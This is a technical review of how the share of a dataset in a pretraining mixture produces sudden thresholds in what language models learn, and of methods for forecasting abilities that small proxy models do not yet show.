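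Small models are a useful guide to a filter's effect on loss, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, though they underestimate it. They are much less useful for predicting its effect on abilities, because a proxy can't show that a filter removed an ability if the same proxy trained on unfiltered data never had it. Rathi and Radford tried giving their smaller models medical exam questions, but even the ones trained on unfiltered data were too weak for the scores to be informative. They could show only at 1.8 billion parameters that filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to about chance. O'Brien and colleagues faced a similar constraint and trained until a model could reach 50% on their main biology test.

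The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, and their tests with deliberately corrupted labels show that even a small rise in the error rate makes filtering much less effective. Longer runs also include more of this missed text. If a filter misses 1% of a billion tokens on a topic, the large run includes 10 million of them, while a proxy trained on a thousandth of the corpus includes 10,000. Although the missed text is the same share of both runs, perhaps only the large run contains a given fact often enough for a model of its size to learn it.

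## How a small change of mixture can produce a sudden gain

A model learns a fact only if it appears often enough in the training data, and the frequency required depends on the model's size. A small increase across that threshold can take a model from learning almost none of the facts in a dataset to learning most of them. The main evidence comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, in which Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the details models could recall.

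Each biography gives a made-up person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. All five are random, so a model can't infer one from another. Each time a biography appears in training, its sentences have a new order and varied wording. To test recall, Gu and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the completion as correct only if it matched exactly. Guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time.

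They trained Pythia models from scratch on mixtures of these biographies and FineWeb-Edu. With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, models with 70 million parameters gave these results, averaged over three seeds:

| Share of biographies in the mixture | Recall |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero recall when biographies made up 30% of the training mixture and 80% recall when they made up 40%. The standard deviation between seeds was about three points at most, so the rise isn't noise.

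Model size has a threshold too. When Gu and colleagues held the share fixed and increased the model from 14 million to 410 million parameters, recall stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, then climbed quickly above 60%. Smaller shares required larger models. The jump also appears in the validation loss, so it isn't an artefact of the scoring.

### Longer training barely helps

Gu and colleagues tested whether models at low shares recalled little because they hadn't seen the biographies often enough. They extended the 70-million-parameter run at a 20% share 16-fold, to 512 billion tokens. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall was still near zero. Extending the 410-million-parameter run at the same share fourfold, to about 200 appearances per biography, made no difference either.

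In another comparison, the 70-million-parameter models all saw each biography equally often and differed only in how much web text came between appearances. Recall was 0.5% after 64 billion tokens with biographies at 20% of the mixture, 39.7% after 32 billion at 40%, and 87.1% after 16 billion at 80%.

Gu and colleagues also counted the steps that a 70-million-parameter model needs to reach a given recall. Above a 40% share, halving the share roughly doubles the steps, as one would expect if the model needs a fixed number of appearances. Below 40%, the steps needed grow much faster as the share falls. They fitted an exponential curve to the steps needed for 40% recall at shares of 30% and above. The curve implies that going from a 30% share to 25% multiplies the steps by about 2.7, but at 25% the model needed more than twice as many steps as the curve predicts. The threshold therefore depends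 somewhat on the length of the run, but each further reduction in the share takes far more training to offset. The pattern held across three batch sizes, three peak learning rates and two learning rate schedules.

### Why the facts get all or nothing

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with whatever is worth most per unit of space. As in Dai and Zheng's theory, a fully trained model uses its limited capacity where doing so lowers the loss most. A common estimate of that capacity is about two bits per parameter.

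Let r be the share of biographies in the mixture, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and M the model's capacity in bits. Storing one more bit about a fact saves one bit of loss whenever the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by

r·p.

This gain is the same for every fact, and it doesn't shrink until the model has stored them all. Web text is different because some of its patterns are much more useful than others. If the loss on web text is a constant plus A·M^(−α), one more bit lowers the average loss by

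(1 − r)·A·α·M^(−α−1),

which shrinks as M grows. While this gain is larger than r·p, even with the whole model devoted to web text, the facts get no capacity at all. They start to get some when the two gains are equal:

r/(1 − r) = A·α/(p·M^(α+1)).

For small r, the left side is almost r itself, so the threshold share falls as M^(−(α+1)).

Suppose the threshold share is 10%, α is 0.283, and the facts would fill a tenth of the model's capacity. An ideal model would learn none of the facts at a 10% share, 41% of them at 10.5%, 80% at 11%, and all of them at about 11.3%. If the same facts would fill half the capacity, the model would need a share of about 21% to learn them all. The gain is most sudden when the dataset is small compared with what the model can store.

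The sudden gain is not visible in the total loss. At the threshold, one bit of capacity used for facts lowers the total loss exactly as much as one bit used for web text, so the curve of total loss against model size has no kink there. A developer who tracks only that curve could miss a large change in what the model knows.

Real models change less abruptly than the ideal one. The five details in a biography carry about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies take about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of the capacity of a 70-million-parameter model. In theory, recall should rise from 0% to 100% as the biographies' share of the mixture grows by about three percentage points. In the experiment, recall was only 58% when the share was about 20 points above the level where learning first appeared. The theory assumes that training makes the best possible use of the model's capacity, and these runs probably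 stopped well short of that.

Other work supports the premise that datasets compete for capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 6-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could not reach a low loss on both its original training data and new data. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model trained only on synthetic biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts. When the training data also presented facts as questions and answers, recall from the biographies fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was almost 100%. Using the tokenizer to separate the two formats raised recall to 51.5%, so the competition depends on how the model represents the data as well as on the model's size.

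### Learning more by discarding data

At small shares, r and p affect the threshold only through their product, which is how often a fact appears in the whole mixture. Each model size therefore has a threshold frequency, below which the model doesn't learn a fact:

f_thres ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

This leads to the odd prediction that if a dataset's facts are all just below the threshold, a developer can make the model learn more of them by removing some. With the dataset's share of the mixture fixed, each remaining fact appears more often and can cross the threshold.

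Gu and colleagues confirmed this with 410-million-parameter models and 32 billion training tokens. They report recall over all 1.28 million biographies, and the last column divides it by the fraction kept:

| Biographies kept | Share of mixture | Tokens per biography in a million training tokens | Recall of kept biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 20% | 0.16 | 0.4% |
| 1.28 million | 30% | 0.23 | 0.5% |
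| 800,000 | 20% | 0.25 | 2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 0.28 | 71% |
| 640,000 | 20% | 0.31 | 75% |
| 1.28 million | 40% | 0.31 | 80% |
| 320,000 | 20% | 0.63 | 94% |

Cutting the set from 800,000 to 720,000 biographies makes each one appear only 11% more often, yet recall jumps from 2% to 71%. Keeping half the biographies at a 20% share gives nearly the same recall as keeping all of them at 40%, as the theory predicts. Each row is a single run, but the results are consistent with one another.

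The frequencies also explain why the thresholds in these experiments are such large shares of the mixture. At a 30% share, each of 320,000 biographies gets about one token in a million. If there were only 10,000 biographies, each would reach the same frequency at a share of less than 1%.

A share just below the threshold can be worse than a much smaller one. At 30% with the full set, the 410-million-parameter model lost 2.1 points on a set of general tasks and still learned almost no biographies.

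The method also worked on real text. Gu and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture containing 10% of this text. Discarding half the biographies quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned.

Shortening the facts has a similar effect because each one takes fewer tokens. Adding compact records of name, birth date and occupation equal to 10% of the original text made each fact appear about twice as often, and the model learned four times as many facts. With records equal to 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many.

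### How fast the threshold falls as models grow

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and made the whole set 1% of the mixture. For each model size, they went from the most frequent group to the least and recorded the frequency at which recall first fell below 80%. This threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. A separate fit to the loss on FineWeb-Edu gave α ≈ 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283.

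The measured exponent implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear about 14 times less often, while the predicted exponent implies a factor of 19. The agreement is fairly close for a prediction that uses only the loss on web text.

The main experiments fit less well. The 70-million-parameter models began to recall biographies when each biography supplied between 0.78 and 0.94 of every million training tokens, and the 410-million-parameter models when each supplied between 0.25 and 0.28. The threshold therefore fell by a factor of three to four, but the two exponents imply a factor of eight to ten. This is likely because both sizes trained on 32 billion tokens, so near its threshold the larger model trained on each biography only about 80 times, compared with more than 250 times for the smaller one. The exponent may hold only for models that have trained long enough to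 be limited by capacity.

The same problem affects the largest models in the study. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained these models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. The 10,000 biographies for the larger model would fill less than a hundredth of a percent of its capacity. These two thresholds probably reflect how quickly a model learns rather than how much it can hold, so the evidence for the capacity explanation comes mostly from models with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

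Existing models provide a test at larger sizes, although nobody controlled their data for this purpose. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities with Wikipedia pages, and took monthly page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appears in training data. For each model, they estimated the popularity threshold above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell in a straight line on logarithmic axes as models grew, but the slope varied between families.

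They also fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimate for GPT-4 was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The trend can show the direction of the effect, but it is too loose to locate a threshold.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) offers further support. Larger models did better on facts that appeared fewer than about 1,000 times in the training data, but not consistently better on more frequent ones. We would expect this if the frequent facts were already above every model's threshold.

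### Varied facts blur the jump

All the biographies have the same format and, in the main experiments, the same frequency, so they cross the threshold together. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are more varied and may show a less obvious jump.

A short calculation shows how the blurring works. Suppose the k-th most common fact in a dataset has a frequency proportional to r/k^s. The model learns every fact above its threshold frequency, so the number it learns is proportional to

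(r/f_thres)^(1/s).

With s = 1.5, the value used in the exponent test, doubling the dataset's share increases the number of learned facts by 59%. A model ten times larger learns six or seven times as many facts. Each fact still has its own threshold, but the total number learned rises smoothly. Dai and Zheng assume such a power law for the skills in each domain, so their version of capacity competition produces smooth mixing laws.

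Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar pattern in 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The models answered 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy on each tier rises mainly over a different range of model sizes, but the average over all seven rises almost in a straight line, by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size.

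This is weaker evidence for separate thresholds than it seems, because Li's way of selecting and grouping the questions would produce some steps by itself. Li assigned each question to a tier according to which of six increasingly capable reference models first answered it correctly, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

Recall of real facts can also change very gradually. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

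quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. By this formula, raising quality from 10% to 90% takes about a thousandfold increase in model size. A single topic includes papers that appear in the training data at very different frequencies, so even sharp thresholds for individual papers could produce such a gentle slope.

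The fit also implies that a tenfold larger model can make up for about 1,600 times fewer papers, compared with the factor of 14 to 19 for the biographies. The two figures measure different things, because a topic with ten times the papers doesn't present each fact ten times as often. Smith and colleagues note that new papers mostly add facts instead of repeating old ones. The formula explains 60% of the variation, and the models differ in much more than size. Their data therefore can't confirm or rule out the exponent from the biography experiments.

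Adding a varied source such as Wikipedia will probably produce steady improvement. A sudden gain is more likely when the added dataset is uniform, such as database records turned into sentences, or when the test covers only one narrow kind of fact.

### Thresholds in simple reasoning

Gu and colleagues tested for the same effect on a calculation task. In OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. As they increased the share of this modified collection in the training mixture or the size of the model, accuracy on new slope problems again stayed low and then rose quickly. In a typical run, the model saw less than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of the test problems, so it must have learned a procedure rather than just memorized answers.

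The same pattern appeared when the task was to pick the largest of 30 numbers. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, out of 10⁶⁰ possible lists.

The knapsack argument doesn't obviously explain these results. Its formula for the value of a bit assumes many unrelated facts, each taking up its own space. A rule for finding the largest number takes little space and helps with every example, so it should be worth storing even when examples are rare. The difficulty may instead be that training then takes a long time to find the rule.

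The closest follow-up, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also concerns a task of this kind. The researchers trained 163-million-parameter models to say, for example, which of two countries has the larger area. Example comparisons made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the training text, and the rest was natural text. All the models began by favoring the country that appeared more often in the training text. Those trained with 0.01% or less then settled into picking a country by its position in the question and never learned to compare areas. Signs of real comparison appeared after about 2,500 steps at 0.1% and within the first 1,000 at 1%.

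Chan and colleagues interpret this as a critical density of examples, in line with Gu and colleagues. But the shares Chan and colleagues tested are a factor of ten apart, so the experiment can't show how sudden the change is. Each model also made only two passes over 1.1 billion tokens, of which the examples make up about 110,000 at a 0.01% share. Longer training might have been enough to produce the gain at that share.

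The distribution of the data mattered as well as the amount. Models learned to compare areas earliest when all countries appeared about equally often in both the natural text and the examples. Chan and colleagues found the same stages in the same order in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text alone, although some stages were missing for some tasks and model sizes. Each of these tasks needs at most a short calculation or a comparison of a few numbers, and Gu and colleagues leave more complex reasoning to future work.

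## Forecasting abilities that the small models do not have

A team can't use small models to rank mixtures for a task that all the models fail. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models on the web corpus C4 at 44 compute budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics tests. With a mixture that was 15% code and 10% mathematics, scores on the same tests rose predictably with compute. A team whose small models all score at chance can't tell whether the models are too small or whether even a much larger model would score at chance if trained on the same data.

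Models that score zero may also differ in ability. Suppose a model trained on one mixture writes a correct program 0.1% of the time, and a model trained on another does so 0.4% of the time. With one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, both would score zero 44% of the time. More attempts would separate them, but measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 attempts.

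### From loss to score

One approach is to forecast the loss and then convert it into a score. In 2024, Gadre and colleagues modeled benchmark performance as an exponential function of validation loss. That year, Bhagia and colleagues used a "ladder" of small models to forecast the loss on correct answers, which they then converted into accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues made their two-step forecasts in the same way as Bhagia and colleagues, using an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy.

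The first step works even for models at chance, because their loss still falls as they grow. The second step needs some models above chance, because scores on the flat part of an S-shaped curve do not show where the curve rises or how steeply. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* therefore applies the second step only after an "emergent phase", once models have started to improve on the task.

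Ignoring this requirement can produce badly wrong forecasts. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100%, but the model scored 12%.

Krajewski and colleagues skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute C:

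−ln Q = A/C^α.

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that chance counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q can appear to jump suddenly even though the law is smooth. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, Q rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18% and then 42%.

The law was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for two-step methods, whose errors build up from one step to the next. However, the fit excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy. The law can therefore predict further improvement once scores have begun to rise, but it doesn't help when the proxy model still scores zero.

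Other long-range forecasts are also limited to abilities that the small models already have. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the smaller models already had this ability. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* describes a method that groups tasks by how their difficulty changes with scale, forecasts the predictable groups, and uses those forecasts to estimate the full score. Its average error was 1.55% for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. The method helps when part of a benchmark is predictable, but not when the small models fail all of it.

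If a team's own models all score at chance, it can fit the second step, the curve from loss to score, to other models. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Held did this in 2026 for Delphi, an open series of models trained with one data recipe. He forecast the largest model's accuracy with a curve fitted to models outside the series. This works only if both sets of models score about the same at the same loss, which is doubtful when their training data differ.

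### Scores that give partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, raising that probability from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 0.08% to 1.2%, 12% and 36%. Answer probabilities show the gradual part of this rise, as they did on the coding tests of Magnusson and colleagues.

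Some jumps remain after the metric changes. Snell and colleagues still found a sudden improvement on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) notes that in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, 8% of the datasets with sharp jumps still had them after the metric changed. The jump in recall of invented biographies was also visible in the loss.

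Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and each wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% but one of the wrong answers 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, which a curve for the correct answer doesn't show.

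A continuous score also has to be relevant to the ability being predicted. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, compares rankings of models by loss and by average benchmark score. Agreement was only 42% when the team measured loss on held-out training documents, but 93% when they measured it on validation data selected to match the benchmarks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that averaging the loss over all tokens discards information that helps predict benchmark scores.

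Even the loss on correct solutions can rank models poorly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to rank seven models that almost always failed AIME and another seven that almost always failed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Kendall's τ with the true order was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, where guessing would give 0. These models came from different families, so their loss may partly reflect how familiar the style of the solutions was. The same could happen with small models trained on different mixtures.

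Small models fail some tests because of how the questions are formatted. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a report on a competition in early-stage evaluation, notes that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters stay near chance on standard benchmarks during their first 200 billion training tokens. TII got an informative learning curve from a version of MMLU in which the model completes a text instead of choosing an option, but not from the usual format. In *No Second Run* (2026), the format that gave the highest HumanEval score changed during training. A team should therefore try several formats before concluding that its proxies lack an ability.

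### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. More examples bring it forward further. They measure scale by pretraining loss L and describe the score as a flat line with a bend:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score before the ability appears, E is the loss at which it starts to improve, and A is the slope after that. With D fine-tuning examples, the bend is at

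E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast the model's ability without fine-tuning, they reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, fitted the formula to the results, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the actual bend. The forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four benchmarks. They then left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method could forecast. The limit was a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU and 3.9 on GSM8K, but only about 2 on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment.

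A margin of 0.1 nats is not especially strict. In a separate forecast for Llama 2 on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, they predicted that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, which they estimated corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters. On that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could change the predicted model size by a factor of two to three. Many of their errors were much smaller, but there is no larger Llama 2 model on which to test the APPS forecast.

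They also used the method to compare pretraining corpora. OpenLLaMA's first and second versions differ only in their training corpora, and the second starts to improve on MMLU earlier. They correctly predicted this order by fine-tuning 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. This is encouraging, but a random guess would get a single comparison right half the time. Fine-tuning could also hide a difference between mixtures by supplying examples that one of them lacked.

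A model's response to fine-tuning may be useful for comparing pretraining data. *No Second Run* reports that for most models, scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data. Two checkpoints can score the same before fine-tuning and differ afterwards because their slopes differ. Comparing mixtures this way requires at least two amounts of fine-tuning data, because a single amount can't separate a higher starting score from a steeper slope.

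### Giving the small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues leave the small models unchanged and make the test easier. They do this in three ways:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing combines the model's scores for each next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model.

Each method has a hint level H, and H = 0 is the original test. Accuracy rises smoothly with H, and more help has much the same effect as a larger model. They fit both effects together:

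accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b)·σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃)).

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a and b are its upper and lower limits, and F is the floor for models that can't do the task. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts hint level into powers of ten of compute. If it were 3, a hint level of 0.5 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^1.5, or about 32. Small models with hints can therefore show the part of the curve that they can't reach without hints.

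Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs. When the hint was the solution with half its words masked, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied logit mixing to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within three percentage points of its actual 25.9%. The prediction from an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

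A thousandfold reach is far more than fine-tuning has achieved, but it required a good teacher with the same tokenizer. Most Delphi models scored 12% or less under truncation even when they saw the complete solution, so they were too weak to use that kind of hint well. The forecasts also depended on repeated runs. The average error with logit mixing was 10.2 points in the original series, which had only one seed for most compute budgets, and fell to 3.3 points with more seeds and budgets.

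Because the main results leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Delphi also has only one data recipe, so nobody has tested whether hinted forecasts can be used to choose between mixtures.

Hints can already help rank weak models, which is closer to what a team choosing data needs. The seven models compared on AIME had true accuracies between 0.06% and 0.81%, and one hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as well as five ordinary attempts. The ranking was best when the models saw 70% of the solution and much worse when they saw all of it.

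### How often the forecasts fail

The successes above come mostly from tasks on which performance rises smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how common such tasks are among the 46 that Gadre and colleagues had studied. Performance closely followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy, or jumped.

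The other 61% may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped rise as a failure of the straight-line law, although a team with some models on the rising part could fit a curve to it. Krajewski and colleagues got good fits on all 12 of their benchmarks with a more flexible curve and a fixed training recipe. But a team can't know beforehand which kind of task it has, because the small models it would use to find out perform at chance.

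Performance on the same task can also follow different trends in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues had used. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose smoothly as loss fell in one experiment but went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in one experiment only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A smooth trend in one team's experiment is therefore weak evidence that another team's models will show one.

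### When the random seed decides

A forecast can also fail because runs that differ only in their random seed can end differently. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that learned a general method and those that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump in performance at the first size where the run succeeded.

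They found the same pattern when they varied the data. They replaced the final attention layer and output layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with random values, then trained it further on news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs were around or above chance. Runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were already consistent at 10%.

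The two groups also appeared with a continuous measure: at the 10% share, the distribution of MMLU loss still had two peaks. The distribution of training loss had only one, so a team that monitors only training loss would miss the split. This split is mostly about whether the model gives a valid answer at all, since guessing would score 25%. The models also started with most of their pretrained layers intact, so the experiment is a weak guide to how often seeds matter in a full pretraining run.

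Even so, one proxy run per mixture can be badly misleading near such a threshold. Suppose an ability appears in 60% of runs with one mixture and 30% with another. If each mixture is run once, the better one will come out ahead 42% of the time, the worse one 12%, and they will tie the remaining 46%. Running more seeds solves this for the proxies, but the team will train the large model only once, so the best possible forecast for that run is a probability. The invented biographies were a simpler case, because recall barely differed between seeds.

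### The same loss with different data

Changing the data is harder to forecast than changing the scale because it can shift the curve from loss to score. Take two invented mixtures, with

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(10(L − L₀))).

L₀ is 2.20 for mixture P and 2.40 for mixture Q. At target scale, P reaches a loss of 2.30 and scores 27%, while Q reaches a loss of 2.35 and scores 62%. Someone who forecast both losses perfectly but used one shared curve to convert them to scores would choose P, the wrong mixture.

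Snell and colleagues measured both versions of OpenLLaMA on the same C4 validation text and found that the second started to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. A curve fitted to the first version would therefore have predicted that the second would start improving later than it did.

The choice of validation text can even reverse which pretraining dataset looks better. Lourie and colleagues looked at models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 or RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 scored much better at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers the loss on code without improving HellaSwag scores much. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the models trained on RedPajama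 looked better when loss was measured on C4 text but worse when it was measured on code.

Measuring loss on the task's own correct answers should reduce this problem, since unrelated text no longer affects the result. The mixtures still may not share one curve, because training data can also change the probabilities of the wrong options. Fitting a separate curve for each mixture would be safer, but it requires models trained on each mixture that score above chance, which the team doesn't have.

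Losses themselves are easier to carry from one dataset to another. Krajewski and colleagues cite work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), who found that losses on different datasets can be predicted from one another. Standard scaling laws suggest why. Suppose the losses under two mixtures are L₁ = E₁ + a/C^α and L₂ = E₂ + b/C^β. Eliminating the compute C gives

L₂ = E₂ + b·((L₁ − E₁)/a)^(β/α).

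If the two losses fall at the same rate, so that α equals β, this is a straight line. A team with many runs on an old mixture could then estimate the curve for a new one from a few pairs of small models. But this predicts only the new mixture's loss, and the team still needs to predict the score from that loss.

### The order in which skills appear

The order in which models learn skills may be easier to predict than the scale at which they learn them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and records when each skill reaches a fixed accuracy. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when every model had the same accuracy threshold. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), changing the seed typically moved the point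 when a model learned a hard task by 300 to 3,600 training steps, but models still learned easy tasks before hard ones.

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, tested whether the sequence of data mixtures used to train a small model can guide the training of a large one. They continued training pretrained models on five simple reasoning skills until the loss on each had fallen by a set factor. In each round, the skill furthest from its target received the most data. They recorded the resulting sequence of mixtures for a 70-million-parameter model. Then they trained a 12-billion-parameter model on evenly mixed data for three rounds to see which stage of the sequence it matched, and used the rest of the sequence to continue its training.

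Across eight runs, the 12-billion-parameter models reached all the targets with 39% fewer training tokens than when trained on equal shares of each skill. The average reduction per run was 31%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 51%. In another experiment, on five MMLU subjects, replaying a small model's sequence in its original order reduced the number of training rounds by 60%. Averaging the sequence into one fixed mixture reduced the number by only 10%, and reversing the sequence reduced it by 6%, so a single best mixture from small models would have missed most of the benefit.

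The runs were very short. The eight comparison runs with equal shares used about 825,000 tokens in total, so the result may not hold for pretraining. The targets were also reductions in loss that the 70-million-parameter model could reach. A small model can put the skills it learns in order, but Choi and colleagues did not test whether it can place a skill it never learns in that order.

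## Testing for a data-driven threshold before a large run

Most forecasts of new abilities keep the training data fixed and change only the scale. A developer who suspects that one dataset will give the large model a new ability has to vary the data too. The experiments with invented biographies suggest how to do this before the run starts:

1. Name the ability, the test for it and the data that might produce it. Decide what score will count as having the ability.
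2. Train models of several sizes on several shares of that data. Keep the rest of the mixture as it will be in the planned run.
3. Find the threshold share at each size.
4. Fit a straight line to the thresholds against model size, with both on logarithmic axes.
5. Extend the line to the planned size with an error range, and compare the result with the planned share.

The team should set the cutoff in step 1 before seeing any results. In the biography experiments with 70-million-parameter models, reaching 5% recall required a biography share of about 28%, and reaching 50% recall required about 43%. Choosing the cutoff afterwards could therefore change the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

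### An example at 100 billion parameters

Suppose the threshold share is 10% at 1 billion parameters and the planned model has 100 billion. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, the theory gives an exponent of 1.283 for how fast the threshold falls with model size, and the measured value was 1.152. The threshold at 100 billion parameters is then

10%/100^1.283 = 0.027% or 10%/100^1.152 = 0.050%.

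A planned share of 0.04%, or 4 billion tokens in a 10-trillion-token run, is above the threshold with the first exponent and below it with the second. Real sources often have shares this small. For example, Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining data.

Strictly, the theory applies to the ratio r/(1 − r), not to the share r. Using the ratio raises both estimates by about a ninth, to 0.030% and 0.055%, and 0.04% still falls between them. An exponent measured on biographies may not hold for other data, so the team should estimate its own.

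Suppose models with 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters have measured thresholds of 37%, 20% and 10%. The fitted exponent is about 1.2, which predicts a threshold of 0.044% at 100 billion parameters. If adjacent tested values of r/(1 − r) differ by a factor of 1.5, each threshold could lie anywhere between two of them. That uncertainty alone gives the prediction a 95% range of 0.013% to 0.15%, because the fit uses models that differ only fourfold in size to predict the threshold for a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested.

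If a 4-billion-parameter model had a threshold near 2%, adding it to the fit would narrow the range to 0.026% to 0.076%. With the same number of tokens per parameter, each run at that size uses 0.16% of the target's compute, so 18 runs (six shares with three seeds each) would use about 3%. Even then, the fit gives only a 36% chance that a share of 0.04% is past the threshold.

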